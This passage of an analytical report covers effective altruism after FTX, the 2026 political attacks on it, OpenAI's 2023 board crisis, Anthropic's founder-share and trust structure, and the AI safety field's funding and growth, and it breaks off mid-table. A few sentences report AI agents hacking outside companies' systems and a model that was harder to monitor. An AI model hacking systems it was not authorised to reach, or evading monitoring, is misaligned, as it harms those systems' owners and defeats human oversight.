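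In *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 adults between July and September of that year, 51% of the people who passed the strictest test of awareness of effective altruism viewed it positively and 38% negatively. If about 1% of the sample passed that test, as in the other surveys, the result comes from roughly 50 people and could easily be wrong by 14 percentage points.

Participation recovered after a decline. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of at most 10%. It also held its largest conference so far in 2025. Giving What We Can had more than 10,000 lifetime pledges by that year. In the movement's 2024 survey, about 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, though this figure also excludes people who had already left.

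Funding for the movement also continued. *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay in Compact, counts $1.25 billion in 2025 grants from six funders aligned with the movement, nearly eight times what the Future Fund had committed before it failed. The recovery owed much to Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune predated FTX and did not depend on it.

### New boards and new names

Effective Ventures had kept several well-known projects inside two charities, one British and one American. The arrangement saved on administration, but a legal claim against the parent threatened every project at once. In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced that it would break up. Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism have since become separate organizations with their own boards.

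Effective Ventures also decided to sell Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that it had bought as a conference venue. Torres puts the price at $18.5 million and compares the movement's leaders to televangelists who preach modesty and live in mansions. Open Philanthropy, not FTX, funded the purchase, and the buyers had argued that owning a venue would be cheaper over time than renting. Many members did not learn of the purchase until Torres publicized it in late 2022, soon after they had found out how little they knew about Bankman-Fried.

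In November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It said it did so because it was working more for donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and because people confused it with organizations that had similar names. It did not cite FTX as a reason. The new name may make it easier to attract donors who want to avoid any association with the scandal, but at the time most of the money still came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

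Separate boards and chief executives at least make it clear who is responsible for a failure. In 2026 Robinson publicly apologized for how the Centre had handled a document that an employee gave to its human resources department in autumn 2024. The document contained a complaint about a colleague and the disclosure that she had experienced a sexual assault. The Centre did not investigate until she raised the matter herself in August 2025. Robinson included his own conduct among the failures and promised training and new staff. The breakup of Effective Ventures would not have prevented these failures, since they happened inside one organization.

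### "Nobody runs EA"

Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried by eNCA. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, told AFP that this was a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

This dispersed leadership limited the damage in 2022. MacAskill had no formal authority over the whole movement, so his loss of standing did not stop GiveWell from assessing malaria charities. Donors could switch organizations, and members who disliked the philosophers' interest in the far future could keep giving to the poor.

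Power can be unequal even in a movement without formal leaders. In the early 1970s, the feminist writer Jo Freeman argued from the women's movement that groups that deny having leaders usually have an informal elite of friends. Outsiders cannot vote these people out because nobody admits that they are in charge. Effective altruism has similar features. A few grantmakers decide which projects can hire staff, and senior figures meet at an invitation-only gathering, the Meta Coordination Forum. Unlike the Sierra Club's members in 1969, ordinary members cannot replace any of them.

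In the follow-up survey after FTX's collapse, 41% of responding members agreed that the movement had "a vacuum of leadership" and 22% disagreed. One of the researchers warned that the question was somewhat leading and gave the answers little weight.

In autumn 2026 Manifund, which channels donations to projects in the movement, hired Ellison after her release from prison. The hiring tested how much power the Centre had. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) describes the job as administrative and reports that it caused "considerable uproar", while Robinson said that it carried real influence over finances and philanthropy. He wrote that he believed in second chances, but that Ellison had not yet earned back the community's trust and the Centre would not have hired someone with a recent fraud conviction for a finance role. He also conceded that "nobody runs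 EA" and that Manifund could hire whom it liked.

The Centre's one sanction was to refuse Manifund recruiting booths at its events for the foreseeable future. In Frickel and Gross's theory, one of a movement's main needs is places where members can meet recruits, so control of the conferences gives the Centre real power. But Robinson could impose the penalty only after Manifund had made its decision.

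The FTX affair had shown the same weakness on a much larger scale. Dispersed leadership made the movement easier to repair after the collapse, but it had also meant that nobody was responsible for vetting Bankman-Fried, a donor many organizations relied on. Each organization could be reassured by the others' trust in him. The breakup of Effective Ventures disperses the movement further without addressing that problem.

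### A founder tries to change direction

In October 2025 MacAskill published an essay, originally a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, on what the movement should do now that AI was advancing quickly. He described two attitudes he had encountered among effective altruists. Some, especially in AI safety, saw effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that could be left to fade. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

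MacAskill proposed a third course, in which the movement would help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This work would address problems that AI safety usually leaves out, such as whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, whether a small group could use AI to seize power, and who should govern space. He argued that these problems were as important as technical safety and much more neglected.

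He also gave rough targets. At least 30% of the movement's teaching material and perhaps half of its online public debate should deal with such questions. About 15% of its people should work on causes outside the established ones, rising to 30% or more later. But few organizations could yet employ them, so he expected most people to pursue other careers until the field was ready.

The essay was equally critical of the movement's response to FTX. MacAskill thought that leaders had adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for the brand instead of what was true and important. In his view, this had made online discussion dull without making the movement popular. He argued that effective altruism would be controversial whatever it did, so its members might as well say what they believed.

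MacAskill held no office, so he had to persuade people, and he told readers to work out for themselves where they could do the most good. In Weber's terms, this is influence rather than authority. But few other members could have presented a memo to the movement's senior figures and then started a general debate about its purpose.

There is little sign that the Centre changed course to suit MacAskill. He wanted the movement to care less about how fast it grew and more about how well its members thought, but the Centre called growth the "cornerstone" of its strategy for 2025 and 2026. In May 2026, hbesceli (2026) still complained in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* that the Centre's approach was leading the movement in the wrong direction and that it had become more ideological. MacAskill wrote that public relations experts generally added little, but Robinson has described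 developing a communications strategy with several consultants.

MacAskill also faced a trend that an essay could not easily reverse. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. AI safety now has its own jobs, training programmes and funders, so they can do that work without the parent movement. Forethought, where MacAskill works, can pursue his agenda whether or not effective altruism adopts it.

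### The campaign of 2026

The Trump administration made effective altruism a political enemy in September 2026. Over the summer, AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, and the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development. On 14 September Trump said of an AI takeover that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to Scribner, Trump adviser David Sacks said that organizations linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted regulation which would hold America back. The posts were part of a pro-AI meme campaign described in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

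A memo by a political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the adviser tried to present effective altruism as a "cultish" fringe group that preferred "shrimp over families", a reference to members' interest in animal suffering. The memo named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the people who built the network. It also mentioned Bankman-Fried, but did not connect him to the other complaints.

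Conservative writers made the connection more directly. Strom (2026) is titled *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. The financial claim has a basis in fact, since Bankman-Fried's companies were early investors in Anthropic, but the bankruptcy managers had sold all the shares by 2024. Carroll (2026), in *Effective altruism*, called the movement "the atheist religion of the global tech elite", and the New York Post called it a "wacky cult". Torres, a critic from the left, also calls it a dangerous cult. If "cult" implies obedience to one person, it is a poor description of a movement without a leader, but it may be a fair complaint about members relying too much on one another's opinions.

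Wang (2026) also used the old FTX money as evidence of a conspiracy. His article in the student paper the Stanford Review, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win support for a slowdown. One connection he cited was Page Hedley, who led a non-profit that supported an open letter on the subject from 1,300 employees of AI companies. Hedley had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund. But he worked there in 2024 and 2025, at least a year after the fund had ceased to exist. Wang does show that many of the people involved knew each other or shared funders, but this is normal in political campaigning and does not show that they manufactured the concern.

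The movement had no spokesperson, so individuals replied in different ways. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) wrote that donors following GiveWell's advice had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He added that he was not an "AI doomer". In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) argued that the public was judging the movement by a loud minority. She noted that MacAskill had found Yudkowsky and Soares's book disappointing, and that AI safety was becoming a separate movement. Robinson told AFP that the attention was a chance to explain effective altruism to newly curious people.

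Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", and her brother Dario, the chief executive, has also denied being a member of the movement. Because effective altruism has no membership list, no one can settle who belongs to it, which makes it easier for people to disown the movement and for critics to link them to it.

The campaign does not seem to have made Americans less worried about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that public hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. The campaign was then less than two weeks old, and the hacking incidents are a more likely cause of the increase. Singer cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people who know effective altruism's ideas support it, and Robinson pointed to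 attendance at an October conference in New York as a sign that the movement was "on an up". Neither is a comparison of opinion before and after the attacks.

### Closeness to the AI companies

The administration accused effective altruists of trying to hold back the AI industry, while other critics accused them of being part of it. The movement's ties to the industry go back to at least 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Many of Anthropic's early staff and funders came from the movement.

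A critic inside the movement has described how these ties could distort its judgement. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top priority, so many took jobs at AI companies. Some of the companies became enormously valuable and made their employees rich. The employees then gave money to organizations the movement recommended, including some that evaluate the same companies. Even if everyone acts honestly, the evaluators may find it hard to reach a conclusion that would ruin their donors.

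MacAskill's sympathetic essay confirms part of this. He expected the rising value of AI companies to leave hundreds of people with very large sums to donate, totaling billions of dollars. He saw the money as an opportunity and worried mainly that the movement would not know how to spend it well. Jacobin draws the opposite conclusion, that effective altruists' "circle of moral concern" increasingly ends with other effective altruists. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth.

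Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that "humanists" should lead the opposition instead. This disagreement is about aims as well as money. Some effective altruists think that AI systems might matter morally, and MacAskill wants more people to study the question. People who take it seriously may be more willing to debate whether humans should control the future.

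Defenders have several answers. Robinson says that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Olvera describes most AI safety work as narrow research on subjects such as computer chips and cybersecurity, and says that many newcomers care about AI but have no interest in effective altruism. Singer credits effective altruists with inspiring company leaders to call for a slower pace. The employees who signed the open letter also asked the government to restrain their own employers.

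These replies answer the claim that effective altruism is a front for the industry, but they do less to answer the worry about independence. The proportion of money that goes to malaria has no bearing on whether an AI evaluator depends on donors who own shares in AI companies, and people can support a slower pace while opposing the complete halt that Williams's title refers to.

The financial risk also resembles the one the movement faced in 2022. A crash in AI shares would make most of the hundreds of employees who donate poorer at the same time, so having them as donors instead of one billionaire offers less protection than it seems to. Grantmakers could reduce the danger by building reserves and publishing their holdings in AI companies, and evaluators could refuse money from the staff of any company they assess. Each organization would have to adopt such rules for itself, because no body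 in the movement can impose them.

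## OpenAI and Anthropic: founders' authority in company rules

Unlike effective altruism, which has no body that can give the whole movement orders, a company can give its staff orders and has rules for who may dismiss whom. This report covers OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the movements because their founders cited the dangers of AI as a reason for starting them, and because both companies tried to write rules that would bind the founders themselves.

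Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In 2019 it needed far more money for computers, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investment and pay limited returns. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. OpenAI advised investors to view their money in the spirit of a donation. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

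### Five days in November 2023

The board then had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher. McCauley and Toner had links to effective altruism. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive, and Altman could not appeal to shareholders because a non-profit has none.

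On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*), but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, and he and three senior researchers resigned within hours. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public.

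On Saturday an executive told staff that there had been a breakdown in communication and that the board had not acted over financial wrongdoing or safety practices. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday he came to the office with a guest badge to negotiate, but the talks failed and the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

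The staff letter came out on Monday. Its signatories told the directors they were incapable of overseeing OpenAI and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 by the end of the day. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

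Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not at first regain their board seats.

The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The lawyers found that trust had broken down. They concluded that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. That May, Toner gave her own reasons for removing him. She alleged that Altman had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT or his ownership of an OpenAI investment fund, and had misinformed it about safety processes. Altman disputed her recollection, and Taylor cited the review in response.

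### Loyalty or money

One reading of these five days is that a founder's personal authority outweighed the board's legal authority. The directors never lost their right to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled them. But by Monday almost nobody at OpenAI would obey them, so in Weber's sense they had little authority left. Three researchers had resigned on the first evening, before Microsoft offered anyone a job.

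Employees may instead have signed the letter to protect their money. Much of their pay came as stakes in the subsidiary's future profits. That autumn, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy some of these stakes in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Signing also carried little risk for anyone who expected a job at Microsoft. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressured to sign and did not want to work at Microsoft.

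Murati and Sutskever signed the letter demanding Altman's return, although both had supplied the case against him. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had given the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other, and that much of the material came from Murati. Their signatures are therefore hard to attribute to loyalty or to a belief in his exceptional gifts. They may have thought that the company would otherwise fall apart.

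Money does not fully explain the staff revolt either. In their letter, employees fairly attacked the directors for failing to justify themselves, and the board might have kept some of the staff if it had published its evidence on Friday. Loyalty and money are also hard to separate as motives, because the value of an employee's stake depended partly on investors' confidence in Altman. A revolt with no share sale pending would be better evidence of loyalty. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not use it without putting the organization at risk.

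Investors had no vote, but they could influence OpenAI in other ways. Microsoft, its largest patron, supplied the computers it ran on, and Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to resign practical. Von Foerster's laboratory had closed when its patrons withdrew, whereas Microsoft's offer would have kept the staff employed and left the board with little more than the company's name.

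### OpenAI's rules since then

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors. That December OpenAI proposed a structure under which the non-profit would no longer control the business. It dropped this part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, and Microsoft received about 27%. Altman received no stake. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can block a model's release.

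The power that the board used in 2023 therefore still exists on paper. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people ran the company and were supposed to check it. The attorneys general are a more independent check. They had already made OpenAI change its plans, and they don't depend on its employees, so a threat to quit would give employees less leverage over them than over the board.

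### Anthropic's trust and its founder share

Seven people who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in January 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. An eighth, Ben Mann, was there from the beginning, and Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. But he has no part in the founders' voting arrangements, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

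Anthropic's first rules restrained its founders as well as its investors. It was already a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees would eventually elect most of the board. The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful before laws and norms limited the companies building it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They also thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales. The trust was meant to keep the company to its purpose while still letting investors make money.

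The founders had no extra votes at that stage. They got them only as Anthropic prepared to go public, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Its article *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* covers the request to existing shareholders to approve the change. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

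Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as ordinary owners | One vote per share, at most 49.9% of the total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
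| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |

Classes F, T and E pay their holders nothing. The founders' company casts its 50.1% of the vote as a block, and a majority of its members decides how. Wise (2026) stresses in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four founders can therefore outvote the other three and every public shareholder combined. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the founder share's votes are split in proportion to the public vote. If 60% of Class A votes supported a proposal, 60% of the founder share's votes would too. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the founder share.

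The board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, and the founder share and the public together elect the other three, the two Amodeis and one more, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Before the listing, investors with preferred shares filled that third seat (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Since 50.1% decides an election, the founders in effect took that seat from the investors.

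The trust's four seats gave it a majority of one on the board, but in early October one of those seats had been empty since May. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so he would have decided any vote in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three.

The trustees choose their own successors. Four were serving when Anthropic filed for its IPO: the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and the global health executive Neil Shah, who once helped run GiveWell. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no say in daily management or strategy. They do choose the directors who can dismiss the managers.

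Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Altman's staff had no formal vote in 2023 and had to threaten to leave to get him reinstated. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its staff a lawful way to side with the founders against the body that oversees them. The founders would also need the employees' support, which would be some protection if the staff cared more about safety than the founders did.

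### When the founders leave

A founder leaves the voting group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed from the position for "cause". The seven founders could leave one at a time without being replaced.

| Founders remaining | Who decides general shareholder votes | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Any four founders | The trust elects four directors, and the founders decide the other three |
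| 6 | Any four founders, or the public if they split 3–3 | The same |
| 5 | Any three founders | The same |
| 4 | Any three founders, or the public if they split 2–2 | The same |
| 3 | Any two founders | The same |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | Class A shareholders, because the founder share ends | The trust elects the majority, and Class A shareholders the rest |

Founder control becomes more concentrated before it disappears. At the second-to-last stage, two people direct a majority of the votes in a company worth well over a trillion dollars. That power then passes to the public all at once, but outsiders cannot replace all the elected directors in a single year. The board is divided into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to a second Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust keeps its board majority throughout. If Dario Amodei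 left, the board would choose the next chief executive, and the trust's directors would have four of the seven votes.

Successors could change this outcome. Dina reports that the founders may name ranked successors in confidence, and the September report from Reuters counts successors towards the number needed to keep the founder share in force. Lichtenberg mentions only the seven founders. If successors do count, the company might never reach the last row of the table. The method resembles what Weber called designation by the leader, but he expected followers to recognize the chosen heir, and here the shareholders do not know who it is.

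### Giving shares away and keeping the votes

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. They own about 240 million shares each, or roughly 1.69 billion together, which is about 10% of the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The pledged shares are worth about $80 billion at the last private funding round's price of $58.90 a share, and would be worth about $160 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that some on Wall Street expected.

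The founders can make these gifts without losing their votes. After giving away 80% of their shares, they would own about 2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the general vote. Each could even give away 98% and stay in the voting company, and the seven would then own about 0.2% of Anthropic between them. Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts whose donors give up ownership but recommend where the money goes. He still votes those shares under agreements with the funds.

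This could give a founder influence long after leaving Anthropic. A founder who retires loses the seat in the voting company but can keep recommending grants for decades, and may still vote shares that a charity owns if the agreements allow it. The founders' influence over AI would depend largely on who gets the money. They would gain little from gifts to malaria programmes, while gifts to AI safety groups would add to the reliance on AI-company money that already worries some effective altruists.

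Anthropic has also put 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $50 billion at the same price. Those shares are Class N, so they have no votes while the fund holds them.

### Protection from shareholders, and from whom else

The best argument for founder control comes from 2023, when investors helped to reverse the OpenAI board's decision even though they had no vote. Public shareholders normally have votes, and could replace directors who delayed a profitable model because it was dangerous. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. It has restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and says it gave up image and video generation to save computing power for research and safety. Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can make such choices without being voted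 out. Seven people share this power at Anthropic, whereas Elon Musk alone kept it at SpaceX, which went public the same year.

Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. This may reassure investors, but the figures measure returns, not whether founders keep to a mission.

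Critics answer that shareholders are sometimes right. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares, spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter. At Anthropic, public shareholders cannot change the outcome of any general vote. According to its filing, Anthropic also uses an exemption for companies controlled by one holder, which allows Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, to sit on the committee that handles board nominations.

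Taking power from shareholders does not by itself give any to the public. It protects the mission only while the founders hold to it, and their valuable shares and competition with rivals give them reasons to drift. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus already plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and the trustees' careers support this view.

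That leaves the trust as the main internal check on the founders, and Anthropic presents it as a check. It is stronger than critics of the founder share sometimes acknowledge, because four directors can dismiss a chief executive even if the founders object. OpenAI's board also had that power. To make a dismissal last, Anthropic's directors would need reasons they were willing to publish and enough employees willing to stay under a new chief executive.

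## How far AI safety still depends on its founders

OpenAI and Anthropic employ only some of the people who work on AI safety. By late 2026 the field also had government institutes, university groups, training programmes and a regular place at the main machine-learning conferences. Very little of this would stop if Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Ord or MacAskill retired, but much more of it depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple.

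### Counting the field

The most detailed head count of people working on AI safety dates from September 2025. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organizations, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had in the field. The estimates total about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

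These figures are rough. The list includes Apart Research twice, with different numbers. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the centre had about 18 technical researchers, not 10. The same person said the list left out Chinese groups and academics who do not use the label "AI safety". The list credits a Cambridge institute with 25 people, but a staff member there thought perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. Overall, the list probably undercounts the field.

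The founders' own organizations make up very little of the count. The compiler treats the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI's technical research as closed, and lists five people at MIRI under advocacy. Five is too low, since MIRI's communications team alone had about seven, but the true number would still be a tiny part of the total.

About 135 of the people on the list worked for governments: 75 at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British and American bodies began as "AI Safety Institutes" in 2023, and both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. A new minister can change such a body more than any founder's departure could. Laws are harder to change than these bodies. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California's governor vetoed a safety bill that year but signed a narrower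 one in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

Training has grown too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The 2025 head count includes more than a dozen university groups, such as those at MIT, New York University and Peking University.

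Conference papers better show how far the research has spread. In 2026 a small team had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. The model classified nine papers from 2019, or 0.3% of that year's total, as AI safety. For 2026 it found 999, or 8.3%, before counting NeurIPS.

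The team also searched the full texts for links to known safety organizations and funders. It found them in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers it could retrieve from 2026, or about 16%. The real share is somewhat higher, because the search covered a fixed list of organizations and could miss a late acknowledgement. The count of safety papers also includes work such as making chatbots harder to trick, whether or not its authors worry about extinction. Even so, most of the growth seems to have come from people outside the founders' circles.

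Their subjects also differ from the founders'. Agent foundations, the mathematical work that MIRI took up under Muehlhauser, accounts for 27 of the 2,328 safety papers, while interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, accounts for 657. The annual number of safety papers rose from 370 in 2024, the year Bostrom's institute closed, to 744 in 2025. The field could therefore grow without the institute, though this doesn't show that the institute had been unimportant, because growth had already accelerated after ChatGPT appeared.

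### Hinton and Bengio

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". That view became harder to maintain in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Later that month Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024.

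Frickel and Gross expected movements to emerge when high-status intellectuals had complaints about their field. AI safety started with very few such people. Its most famous scientific supporters, including Hinton, arrived more than 20 years later, and their standing owed nothing to MIRI or Oxford. The number of safety papers jumped soon afterwards, but ChatGPT had appeared only months before Hinton spoke out, so nobody can separate the two effects by dates alone.

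Hinton's authority is still personal. He received the Turing Award for his discoveries about training neural networks, not for his forecasts about superintelligence, and LeCun, who holds the same award, rejects the fear of extinction. Members of the public who believe Hinton rather than LeCun are trusting a person's judgement, much as readers of LessWrong trusted Yudkowsky's. But other scientists had tested Hinton's earlier work for decades, and he was not the only eminent researcher to give the warning.

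Bengio's reputation helped make him chair of the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and governments could appoint another chair. LawZero, the non-profit research group he launched in 2025, would have more trouble replacing him.

Cryptographers have since done something similar. The founders of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, are Shafi Goldwasser, who also won a Turing Award, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. They want to define safety exactly and then design systems that meet the definition, as cryptographers did for secure communication. RESI advertises its founders' record of making vague ideas precise, so for now it too relies on their reputations. But if its researchers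 succeed, anyone with the training will be able to check the proofs.

Personal authority in the field has therefore spread to more people rather than disappeared. That makes each of them easier to lose.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

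Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but stresses that he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon didn't think private companies should make that decision alone.

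Coxon was not a public figure, but his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest, which made him easier to believe, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Confirmation from a senior colleague probably mattered more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which is work he was responsible for.

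The political results are less clear. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits Coxon with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let regulators block catastrophically dangerous models. Nearly a month later, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) indicated that the reported Thune-Klobuchar bill still seemed far from a deal. The speaker of New York's city council did invite Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

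AI safety was also in the news before Coxon resigned. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), published four days earlier, covers OpenAI agents that had hacked into a German website, a new OpenAI model that was harder to monitor, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Hinton and others had given similar warnings since 2023, when there were no such incidents to cite. Coxon probably gained much of his audience because of that summer's events.

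He also did not change what most people voted on. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a late October poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. An unknown insider could hold the public's attention for weeks without any founder's endorsement, but only after events had made people ready to listen, and it gave him no power over what Congress did next.

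### Who pays

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders as of 1 November. The 2025 figures come mostly from published grants, and the 2026 figures from funders' plans, job advertisements and guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
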